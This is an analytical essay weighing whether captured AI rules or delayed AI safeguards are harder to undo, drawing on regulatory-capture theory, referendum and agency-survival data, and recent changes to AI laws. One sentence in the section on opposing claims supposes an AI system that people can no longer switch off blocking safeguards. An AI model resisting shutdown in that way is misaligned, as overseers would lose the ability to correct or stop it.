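# Captured AI rules or delayed safeguards: weighing which mistake is harder to undo

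## The two mistakes and what makes one harder to undo

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) early can be a mistake, and so can waiting. A government that writes rules early knows little about the technology, and may give the companies it regulates rules they can use against their competitors. A government that waits learns more, but the companies and officials who gain from AI grow stronger in the meantime, perhaps strong enough to stop any rule they dislike. People who study the question disagree about which mistake would be harder to reverse.

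### A licence now or in three years

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to license large AI developers. Before releasing a model above some level of capability, a company would have to show a regulator that the model had passed safety tests, and the regulator could refuse permission. The legislature can pass the bill now, or wait three years to find out how often such models do serious harm and whether the tests would catch it.

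The US Congress faces something close to this choice. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as a full licensing regime, under which no advanced model could be released without approval, and compare it with two rival bills. The FRONTIER Act would also create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Schiff had already argued against waiting in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), citing a decade of congressional inaction on social media that left technology companies to regulate themselves.

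American developers would still face licensing if legislators waited. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argued that the executive branch already licenses the most capable models without a statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models from the developer Anthropic, which took them away from the public. Two weeks later its competitor OpenAI, at the government's request, released a new model only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The think tank worries that a president working without published rules could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's. A legislature that waits may therefore leave in place an arrangement that favoured companies could influence at least as easily as a statute.

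The licence in the bill is a *safeguard*, a legal or institutional measure that limits harm from AI or preserves human control over AI and over those who wield it. Whether the country needs the licence depends on whether the harm is real, which nobody in the legislature knows yet. Regulating something that did not need it is a *false positive*, and failing to regulate something that did is a *false negative*.

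| | The harm is real | The harm is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt the licence now** | The safeguard works in time, unless companies bend it to their own use | False positive: developers and customers pay for protection they did not need, for as long as the rule lasts |
| **Wait three years** | False negative: the harm goes unchecked for three years, and possibly for good | The legislature saves the cost of the rule and learns that it can do without one |

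Capture happens when companies shape a rule that governs them to suit themselves. They can do this to a needed rule as well as a needless one, so capture can spoil either outcome in the top row and has no cell of its own. An early licence may be the right decision about the harm and still turn out badly because the companies it covers have captured it.

### How companies capture a rule

In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state can lawfully forbid people to do business, and companies already in a market often want that power used on their behalf more than they want money, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy but a barrier keeps them out. His example was the quota on oil imports,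 which raised what Americans paid for petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. By his figures, $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well, except that refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses so little. Five billion dollars spread over some 200 million Americans comes to about $25 per person per year, less than the value of the time most people would need to learn about the quotas, let alone fight them. The oil companies stood to gain enough to make a campaign worthwhile. Citizens also cannot vote on oil quotas alone, because elections are infrequent and cover every issue at once. A legislator who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to work for a more obliging successor, and cannot count on grateful consumers to make up for the lost support. In this way concentrated interests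 outweigh dispersed ones without anyone having to take a bribe. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this point to a central AI regulator, which could also be captured without corruption.

Licensing is an especially effective way to keep out competitors, because working without a licence is an offence. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that regulated American airlines, had not let in one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell steadily while the freight they hauled grew immensely. An AI licence could have the same effect if the regulator demanded tests that only the three or four largest developers could afford, or based its standards on methods those developers already used.

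Stigler had limited evidence for his thesis. He found, for instance, that American states where railways made short hauls, and so competed most directly with trucks, set stricter limits on truck weight, and he attributed this to the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter on *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation, that thinly populated states have both longer rail hauls and less reason to restrict heavy trucks. They add that governments adopted much environmental and consumer regulation despite business opposition, and that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within about a decade of Stigler's article. His mechanism is a good reason to expect capture, but it doesn't show how often capture happens.

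Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as regulation moving consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should therefore give a testable account of the public interest, show that policy shifted away from it, and show that the industry intended the shift and plausibly caused much of it. Few allegations meet this standard. In October 2026, for example, Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers put the company's business interests ahead of safety and could forestall stronger rules. If the charge is fair, it shows an attempt at capture, but no law has yet changed.

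Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where companies have reduced a rule's benefit but not eliminated it. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. If the legislature is right about the danger the licensing bill addresses, a weakly captured licence would still be better than none, but a strongly captured one would be worse than none.

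### Two opposing claims

The risk in waiting is different. While the legislature gathers evidence, *AI-empowered actors*, meaning companies, officials, groups or AI systems whose political or economic power has grown through AI, may go on gaining power until they can stop a safeguard for good. The *blocking point* is when they become able to do so. A lobby that defeats a bill this year but may lose next year has not reached it. A few companies could reach it quietly, once they employ enough people in enough districts, and give enough to campaigns, that no majority for a licence can ever form. An official could also reach it by using AI to govern without the legislature, as could an AI system that people can no longer switch off. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the political version as a race between policymakers who are still learning and an industry that is still growing.

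The claim that a missed safeguard is the harder mistake to undo rests on this possibility. Under a captured rule, the public pays too much and may be less safe, but elections still take place, courts still hear cases, and the companies shut out of the market have a strong reason to fight the rule. People used means like these to end airline regulation. Past the blocking point, these means are damaged too, so voters might later agree, on excellent evidence, that they had needed the licence, and find that no institution could impose it. Someone can accept this claim and still think that capture is likely and that the blocking point is unlikely to be reached, because the claim is about what remains possible after each mistake. It does assume that capture leaves reform possible and that delay might not.

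Those who think early rules are harder to undo argue that laws tend to persist once passed. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky". A new law changes what businesses expect and how they invest, and compliance work creates jobs and firms that depend on the law. Inertia then keeps even a poor law in place. A rule in one large market can also spread, as California's flammability standard for furniture did when it effectively became national. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, adds that agencies struggle to update their own rules because rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky, and that premature regulation may lock in early designs and entrench incumbents.

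A legislature that has not acted, however, has created no such dependants. Next year it will still have every legal power it has now, plus another year of evidence. Being able to use that evidence is valuable in itself (economists call this option value), as long as the choice stays open. In the meantime, Dickinson and Frazier point out, courts can already apply the law of defamation, negligence and defective products to AI. History also gives this side some support, since the environmental and consumer laws that Carrigan and Coglianese mention bound large, established industries that had resisted them.

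Carpenter and Moss list the features of American government that make policy hard to change: two legislative chambers, the filibuster (a Senate procedure by which a minority can hold up a bill), the presidential veto and the law on administrative procedure. Such obstacles support Dickinson and Frazier's case because they make rules hard to repeal. But most of them make a new safeguard just as hard to adopt. A senator can use the filibuster to block a licensing requirement or to block its repeal. After three years of waiting, a government "can still act" in the sense that it has the legal power to do so, but it may no longer have the votes. These obstacles by themselves therefore give no reason to think that adopting a rule is less reversible than rejecting one.

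The argument for acting early has a similar weakness. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that AI companies could gain great influence over politics and regulation. If they become strong enough to block a safeguard for good, they may also be strong enough to keep a captured rule for good. The examples of successful reform come from airlines and trucking, and no airline had that much power. The argument is therefore inconsistent if it relies on companies being very powerful in the case of delay but ordinary in the case of capture.

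### Chance, time and losses

"Harder to undo" combines three quantities that could in principle be measured separately: the chance that a government ever reverses the mistake, the time the reversal takes, and the unrecoverable loss that builds up in the meantime.

Congress did end airline regulation, but only after about forty years. Travellers did not get back the fares they had overpaid, and nobody can now start the airlines that the board kept out. The Minerals Management Service, the American regulator of offshore drilling, was replaced quickly, but only after a disaster. The essay *Regulatory Capture* reports that investigators found the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it oversaw, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded, killing eleven people and spilling nearly five million barrels of oil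 into the Gulf of Mexico. The Obama administration then abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

The same quantities apply to a missed safeguard. The chance of undoing the mistake is the chance that the legislature still can adopt the licence after waiting, and does. The time includes the years of waiting, the years of argument that follow and any delay before the law takes effect, such as the 18 months in the SAFE AI Act. The losses are whatever harm the licence would have prevented in that period. If Schiff is right about social media, Congress kept its legal power to act throughout, but after a decade the mistake still has not been undone.

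The two sides disagree in large part because they focus on different quantities. Those who fear delay think mainly about the chance of reversing a mistake, which in the worst case falls to zero. Dickinson and Frazier write mostly about time, and about what businesses fail to build while a bad rule lasts. Neither quantity is enough to settle the matter, because the size of the loss also counts. A mistake that a country is certain to reverse after forty years can do more harm than one it never reverses, if the permanent loss is small. A very large permanent loss may deserve attention even if its probability is low.

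### Captured rules and other mistaken rules

A *mistaken rule* is any rule that does more harm than good, whether or not a company bent it. A captured rule is one kind, at least where the capture is strong. A premature rule, written before anyone understood the problem, is another. Other mistaken rules are badly drafted, such as bills in California and New York that tied duties to the amount of computing power used to train a model. The sponsors meant to reach only the largest models, but ordinary progress carries more and more models past a fixed threshold. Dickinson and Frazier, who give this example, also cite the furniture standard for its unforeseen side effect, since manufacturers met it with flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic. They do not attribute either error to capture.

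A captured rule is likely to last longer than a clumsy one. Companies that find a clumsy rule expensive will lobby to get rid of it, while those that profit from a captured rule will lobby to keep it and are best placed to do so.

A rule's survival does not show whether industry has captured it. Carpenter and Moss discuss a federal cotton dust standard that large textile mills stopped trying to change once they had paid to comply. The economist Kip Viscusi concluded that the mills valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that public support, inertia, or the obstacles to changing any American policy could keep a rule in place just as well. They also see reason to question how far capture went at the airline board, even though they consider it the best-documented American case.

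Much of the evidence on how long bad rules last covers mistaken rules in general, or simply laws in general, so it is only a proxy for how long captured rules last. It probably makes captured rules look easier to remove than they are, because a captured rule has an organised and well-funded defender that many mistaken rules lack.

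## Estimating how long a captured rule would last

A legislature considering licensing AI developers would want to know how long the licence would last if the developers captured it. One way to express this is as a *reform rate*, the chance per year that a government repeals or substantially corrects an existing rule. At a reform rate of 10%, a bad licence would more likely than not be repealed or substantially corrected within seven years. At 0.1%, it would probably still be in force, unreformed, a century later. Nobody has measured the rate for captured rules, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers have measured how long laws in general and government agencies last, and the results imply very different rates.

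### Why early rules might stick

Dean Ball, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his big concern was that people would lock themselves into "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bring about the world they were trying to avoid. Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, and he worries that AI could leave most people with little economic role. But he thinks people are still far from understanding the shape of these problems, and that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that choices made now narrow later ones.

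Ball's example is open-source AI, which might limit the imbalance of power between the AI companies and everyone else. If a legislature restricted open models early because it feared misuse, it might later find that it had removed a counterweight it wanted. This loss can outlast the rule, because developers who have left the field do not return as soon as it is repealed. Even a high reform rate would therefore not fully answer his worry.

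Dickinson and Frazier argue that statutes are also hard to change for a political reason. Voters reward visible action, whereas a legislator who revises a law has to explain a change that may look like backtracking. Their example is the environmental impact statement, which American law requires for major federal projects and which may cost between $250,000 and $2 million to prepare. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found little information on whether the analyses are worth their cost, yet the requirement persists. This shows that a rule can survive without evidence in its favour, though it doesn't establish that the rule is a mistake.

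Some people who want governments to prepare early also worry about overregulation. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI warned that overregulation could stifle innovation and forfeit the benefits of AI. But unlike Ball, LawAI's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue in the essay of the same name that a government cannot wait until very powerful AI exists, because it needs years to build the institutions that could govern it.

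### Evidence from close referendums

The useful measure of how sticky laws are is *policy persistence*, the extent to which passing or rejecting a policy once still determines, decades later, whether it is in force. Measuring it requires comparing policies that passed with similar policies that failed. Counting how many old laws are still in force would not be enough, since a law may last for a century because each generation likes it and would have passed it anyway.

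The economist Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford University made the first systematic comparison of this kind, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). He traced the history of more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%.

His method, called regression discontinuity, compares measures that narrowly passed with measures that narrowly failed. A measure that wins 50.3% of the vote is about as popular as one that wins 49.7%, and bad weather could have swapped their results, but only the first becomes law. He estimates how a measure's chance of being in force decades later varies with its vote share, separately for measures below and above the threshold for passing, and then looks for a jump at the threshold. Popularity changes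 only slightly there, while legal status changes completely, so passage is the likely cause of any jump.

Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After 100 years, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers passed in the first years or decades after their defeat, and then the gap between the two groups more or less stopped closing. According to Stanford's social science institute, IRiSS, he obtained the same result with referendums in other countries and with legislation in the US Congress. Those samples are much smaller and cover shorter periods.

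He attributes persistence mainly to falling attention. A policy gets onto the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Afterwards interest drops back towards normal, whether the policy passed or failed, and nobody tries to reopen the question. He found no evidence that voters come to support a policy after living with it. The size of a policy's effects, by his own rating or by official cost forecasts, also made no difference to how long it lasted. Policies that directly affected more people, or that had more news coverage before the election season, persisted somewhat less. An AI licence would probably be in this more visible group, which is a reason to expect a higher reform rate than his average, though the effect was not dramatic.

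People who fear early AI rules can point out that nearly four in five of the narrow winners were still in force after a century, while those who fear delay can point out that more than three in five of the narrow losers were not in force by then. If a legislature narrowly rejects the licence, the country may go without one for generations because people have moved on to other things, even if no company ever gains the power to block it.

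However, people in this sample reversed rejections about twice as often as approvals. Nearly 40% of the policies that voters rejected were in force a century later, while a little over 20% of those they approved were not in force. This somewhat supports the view that early rules are harder to undo. But sponsors of a losing measure were always free to try again, and people who warn about delay fear that sponsors of an AI safeguard might not have that freedom.

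Evidence from close votes also may not apply to decisive ones. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) examines this problem in referendums on school spending, where narrow approval raised local house prices. The paper warns that the size and direction of that effect could differ where the vote was decisive, because those districts may differ from evenly split ones in other ways. An AI licence might pass by a wide margin or have hardly any support outside the industry.

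Freitas-Groff checked for this by looking at states that require more than a simple majority, where the close votes involve more popular measures, and found much the same persistence. In a later version of the paper, he also simulated policies with more than 55% support. Their persistence after 100 years was about a quarter smaller, because popular policies tend to pass eventually even if they fail at first. The finding therefore seems to extend beyond close votes, though more weakly.

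He counted a policy as in force if some version of it was, which is a more serious problem for estimating the reform rate. If a legislature kept a captured licence but removed the provisions that shut out small developers, he would have counted the licence as surviving, even though the public would have got most of what it wanted. His figures therefore understate how often governments correct rules. He also had too few cases on any single subject to say whether technology regulation follows a different pattern.

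Freitas-Groff found that failed bills in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes, where legislators can adjust the rate. An AI licence also has many adjustable parts, such as the level of capability at which it applies, the tests it requires and the exemptions it allows. If Congress rejected a licence this year, a few years later it might adopt a duty to publish test results instead. Whether this would count as undoing the mistake depends on how much of the harm the weaker rule would prevent.

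### Evidence from federal agencies

A captured rule usually needs an agency to run it, and American agencies end much more often than the referendum results might suggest. Scholars long believed that agencies rarely end. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied 421 agencies and found that only 27 had ended. But Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, noted that Kaufman's sample consisted largely of survivors, because he had looked at the agencies that existed in 1923 and those that existed in 1973 and missed every agency created and closed in between.

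Lewis instead used the official *United States Government Manual* to list the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies and a few other types. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies, or 59%, had ended. Lewis gives the share as 62%, apparently by subtracting the 38% he describes as still operating when the data stop, but neither percentage matches his counts. In a follow-up article two years later, he reported 250 out of 423, which is also 59%. The 426 agencies existed for 6,550 agency-years in total, so on average about 3.8% of existing agencies ended each year.

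Party politics explains many of these endings. People who failed to stop an agency's creation try to close it when they gain power. Lewis estimates that an agency faced a 67% higher risk of termination if the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency as when control was divided. It more than tripled when one party had controlled both at the agency's creation and the other party later controlled both. The reform rate for an AI licence would therefore depend partly on whether the parties disagreed about it. If both parties supported the licence, or if the licensed companies gave money to both, a change of government might make little difference.

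The risk also changes with an agency's age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the data without the agencies meant to be temporary from the start. Of the remaining 398 agencies, 57% had ended by the end of 1997. The researchers found that the risk starts low, peaks and then declines. The peak comes at about five years in the raw data and between five and twelve years in their fitted models. Their best estimate is twelve.

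Their explanation is that politicians learn about agencies mostly from rare pieces of bad news, such as a scandal or a safety disaster. Closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so it makes sense to wait for more evidence first. A new agency is fairly safe because it hasn't yet had time to fail. After several years, politicians can tell which agencies are worst and close them, while those with good records may go on indefinitely. In 1989, for example, after hundreds of American savings institutions had failed in the savings and loan crisis, Congress abolished the board that regulated them.

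A captured regulator might survive this process for longer than an incompetent one. If it quietly refuses licences to newcomers, it causes no explosion or bank failure, and the public never sees the products that the excluded companies would have made. Carpenter and Lewis had no measure of each agency's support from interest groups, so their data can't test this. But a legislature can use their data as a rough guide to when to review an AI regulator. If politicians are going to close a bad one, they will probably do it in its first dozen years or so, and after that its chances of survival improve.

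### Why insulated agencies last longer

Congress often protects an agency from the president. It can create the agency by statute, give the president's appointees fixed terms, require a balance of parties among them, or exempt the agency's budget from White House review. Until the 1980s it could also exclude the agency from the president's power to propose reorganisations, which took effect unless Congress objected. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) found that agencies with any one of these protections lasted longer than agencies without it. About 60% of agencies exempt from budget review were expected to survive fifty years, compared with 20% of other agencies. The difference was smaller for fixed terms, at 35% compared with 25%.

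Some protections make an agency harder to close, since a president can abolish by order what an earlier president created by order, but needs Congress to abolish what a statute created. Lewis thinks this is only part of the reason protected agencies last longer. Presidents differ sharply from one another, while the typical member of Congress changes slowly. An agency that presidents cannot easily redirect will probably stay close to what Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to close it. Lewis assumed this closeness rather than measuring it, because no measure of policy works for every agency. In support, he notes that agencies with fixed terms and party balance last longer, even though these features hardly make an agency harder to close.

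Even after he allowed for their protections, regulatory agencies also had a better chance of surviving fifty years (48%) than other agencies (25%). For the AI licence, fixed terms would make it harder for a president to favour one developer over another, but they would also help the regulator survive if developers captured it.

Such protection may be weaker now than in the period Lewis studied. According to a reader's comment in AI Frontiers, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. If the same reasoning applies to a new AI commission, its chance of survival would be lower than the historical rate for insulated agencies.

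### When the agency ends and the rule does not

An agency's rules usually survive its termination, so 3.8% a year is not a reform rate. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if it changed its name, location and functions while much of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining duties. After the savings and loan crisis, new and restructured agencies took over the work of the abolished Federal Home Loan Bank Board.

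An agency's closure can even mean that a policy has grown stronger. The government closed four narcotics agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration, which took on the same work with more commitment. This appears in the data as four terminations. Lewis says that he measures the lifespan of organisational structures, not of functions, and that the federal government rarely gives up a function once it has started performing it.

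The agency data are still relevant to capture because a reorganisation can break up the relationships through which companies influence a regulator, by changing who appoints its leaders and which committees oversee it. That might be enough to correct a captured licence if the problem is how officials apply it. But if the problem is in the statute, such as a testing requirement that only three companies can afford, a new agency would have to enforce the same requirement. The rate at which agencies end is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the rate at which governments correct the rules those agencies enforce.

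### Who defends a captured rule

Freitas-Groff's explanation applies to policies that people forget about, but the beneficiaries of a captured rule remember it. Economists have described two ways their interest in keeping it can grow over time.

Gordon Tullock described the first in 1975 and called it the transitional gains trap. His best-known illustration is the taxi medallion, a permit that an owner can sell. When a city limits the number of taxis, fares rise and the first permit holders make extra profits. The price of a permit then rises until it roughly equals the extra profits it will bring. A driver who buys one at that price makes only an ordinary living, because the original holder has already taken the gain. But if the city lifts the limit, the driver loses everything he paid. So the rule ends up defended by people who never profited from it but would lose money if it were repealed,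 which makes repeal look unfair as well as politically difficult.

The same could happen with AI licences even if nobody could sell one directly. Investors would pay more for shares in a licensed developer if they expected the licence to keep competitors out. Pension funds that bought at the higher price would earn only a normal return, but would lose money if Congress removed the barrier.

Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris described the second way in their 1999 article *Policy Persistence*. People invest to benefit from a new policy, and those investments make the policy worth more to them. They are then willing to spend more on lobbying to keep it than they would have spent to obtain it. Suppose an AI developer spends $50 million on a laboratory that is useful only for the tests its licence requires. The company might have been indifferent to the law before it passed, but now it has an asset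 that helps it against competitors only while the law lasts. A legislature can therefore keep a policy that it would not adopt if it were starting afresh. The large textile mills that stopped opposing the cotton dust standard once they had paid to comply may be an example.

How long a captured rule lasts also depends on how many groups benefit from it. *Crisis of Public Utility Deregulation and the Unrecognized Welfare State* holds that a policy that benefits a broader group keeps broader support as circumstances change. An AI licence that benefited only three developers would have only a few defenders, though rich ones. If hospitals, insurers and testing firms had also built their procedures around the licence, it would be much harder to remove.

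These theories are in tension with the referendum evidence, since Freitas-Groff looked for signs that policies build their own support and found none. The effect may be weak, or few of the policies in his sample may have created a valuable privilege for a small group, in which case the average would hide a strong effect for captured rules. The second explanation seems to deserve more weight here, because public inattention and self-interest can work together. Once the public stops watching, the only ones still following a captured licence are the companies that profit from it and the competitors it shuts out. How soon reform comes may depend on whether any of those competitors survive with enough money to campaign.

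### A range of reform rates

If the yearly reform rate *r* is constant, the chance that a rule is still in force after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. A survival rate of 80% after 100 years therefore implies a reform rate of about 0.2% a year.

Many economists regard US airline regulation as a case of capture. Congress put routes and fares under federal control in 1938 and voted to end that control in 1978, so the rules lasted forty years. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which ran them, didn't close until 1985. If captured rules last forty years on average, the annual reform rate is 2.5%, but one case can't establish an average, and this one is famous partly because reform succeeded.

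| Evidence | Survival | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff: narrowly approved state policies | Just under 80% after 100 years | About 0.2% |
| Lewis: agencies exempt from White House budget review | About 60% after 50 years | 1.0% |
| Lewis: regulatory agencies | 48% after 50 years | 1.5% |
| US airline regulation | 40 years | 2.5% |
| Lewis: all agencies created 1946–1997 | 41% still operating in 1997 | 3.8% |

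The lowest figure is probably too low for an AI licence, because it leaves out corrections that keep some version of the rule in place, and because AI attracts more attention than most subjects of state referendums. The highest is too high because it counts agencies whose rules stayed in force after the agencies ended. A range of 0.2% to 2.5% a year is reasonable for captured rules, with 1% as a sensible middle value. That is lower than the rate at which regulatory agencies end, because rules tend to outlast agencies and captured rules have determined defenders. The choice of 1% is a judgement, and someone who gave more weight to the referendum evidence could defend 0.5%.

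| Reform rate | Still in force after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 60% | 36% |

Even at the top of the range, a captured licence would have a better than three in four chance of lasting ten years, so a legislature that adopts one should not count on a quick repeal. Over forty years, its chance of surviving depends heavily on the rate chosen, so it matters whether the licence would keep doing harm for that long or become irrelevant as the technology changed.

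The real rate of reform would also vary over time. Carpenter and Lewis's results suggest a higher risk in the first dozen years and a lower one later, so a constant rate probably overstates the chance of reform for a rule that has survived its early years. It may understate the chance for a new AI rule, particularly as some governments have already delayed or repealed such rules within a few years of adopting them.

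## Checking the estimate against AI rules already changed or repealed

At a reform rate of 1% a year, a government has about a 2% chance of repealing or substantially correcting a rule within two years. Yet four of the best-known AI rules changed within roughly two years of adoption. If AI rules in general change this quickly, the 1% estimate is too low, and a captured AI licence might be short-lived too.

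| Rule and legal form | From adoption to change | Who sought the change | Effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI (presidential order) | October 2023 to January 2025 (15 months) | President Trump, on taking office | Lighter: the whole order went | Revoked |
| EU AI Act (EU regulation) | June 2024 to July 2026 (25 months) | The European Commission | Mostly lighter: later deadlines and some narrower duties, but two new bans | New bans apply; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
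| Colorado AI Act (state statute) | May 2024 to May 2026 (24 months) | Business critics, then a bipartisan legislative committee | Mostly lighter: a narrower law replaced it | Replacement starts on January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (state statute) | December 2025 to March 2026 (3 months) | Governor Hochul, amid lobbying by technology groups | Mostly lighter than the bill legislators had passed | Amended act starts on January 1, 2027 |

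### How each rule changed

*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) describes President Biden's order as a light-touch measure that imposed no substantive safety mandates and only told agencies to work with AI companies on ways to avert a catastrophe. President Trump rescinded it in one of his first acts, without needing a vote in Congress. The change of party fits Lewis's finding about when agencies end. But in June 2026 his administration placed export controls on two Anthropic models, a much firmer intervention than anything Salib describes in the order.

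The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to sort job applications or assess loans. Those duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law took effect that postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators explained that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The delay was also part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law, which European leaders had called for in late 2024.

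The same law made some rules stricter. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, including bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Both bans have applied since December 2, 2026. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises the largest models, gained powers to demand information and impose fines. But legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which takes some AI in regulated products out of the high-risk category. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures that support this.

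Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. The legislature first postponed it from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). In April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Sponsors introduced a replacement on May 1, and it passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, with the final vote on May 12 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The governor signed it two days later.

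The 2024 act never took effect, and its replacement drops the requirements for risk management and impact assessments. Companies must still tell people when an automated system materially influences such a decision, and people who receive an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) notes that the new law also protects more people, including employees and some who live outside Colorado.

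New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that they rewrite it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her opening proposal copied California's weaker law, SB 53, almost word for word. The rewrite dropped a provision that would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. It also limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, replacing a test based on how much they spent on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the rewrite cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

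New York legislators won back some of their terms in the RAISE Act. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the state created an office to oversee developers. In November 2026 the state opened registration for developers and its attorney general set up an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

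The RAISE Act is a doubtful example of a quick reversal. Hochul could have vetoed the bill, and she agreed to sign it only with the amendments, so they are closer to the last stage of bargaining over adoption than to the repeal of a settled rule. The three months it took to amend the act should not count as evidence of how fast a government can undo a law.

### How much of each rule survived

Freitas-Groff counts a rule as surviving if any version of it remains. Three of the four rules pass that test, and only the executive order is gone. The AI cases therefore conflict less with his long-run figures than the dates suggest. They mainly show governments changing the contents of AI rules.

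An adjustment could also correct most of the faults in a captured AI licence. Legislators can make substantial changes within about two years, as they did in the EU and Colorado.

These four rules do not show how often AI rules are changed or repealed, because they were selected for having changed. Kaufman overestimated how long agencies last by looking mainly at survivors, and looking only at changed rules underestimates how long rules last. The four rules had existed for a combined five and a half years or so before they changed, which would imply a reform rate of over 70% a year. If there were also 36 comparable rules that had each gone two years without a change, the rate would be about 5% a year. A proper estimate would have to include unchanged rules such as the eight original bans in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since February 2025 and which the amending law left in place.

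Timing may also explain much of the difference. Most of the provisions that legislators weakened in Europe, Colorado and New York had not yet started to apply. Few companies will have built a business around a duty nobody has had to meet, so these provisions probably lacked the defenders that Coate and Morris describe, who have invested in response to a rule and want to keep it. A licence that had been running for ten years would have such defenders. The softened EU duty on staff training is an exception because it already applied, but it gave no company an obvious advantage over its competitors.

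### Whether industry had to want the change

AI rules may be easier to reverse than other rules, perhaps because the technology changes quickly and keeps politicians' attention. Or they may be easy to reverse only when the companies they govern want them gone. If so, past changes and repeals are of little help in estimating how long a captured rule would last, because companies would want to keep it.

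Industry pressure is easiest to see in New York. Two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, lobbied against the RAISE Act in the legislature, and technology groups then pressed Governor Hochul to reject it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported. San Francisco Public Press links the act's rewrite to a lobbying campaign that technology interests ran in New York and California at nearly the same time. In Colorado, business groups criticised the 2024 act from the start and have kept up the pressure on its narrower successor. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules before requiring companies to comply. The attorney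 general's department had already offered to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw considered that offer too vague to rely on.

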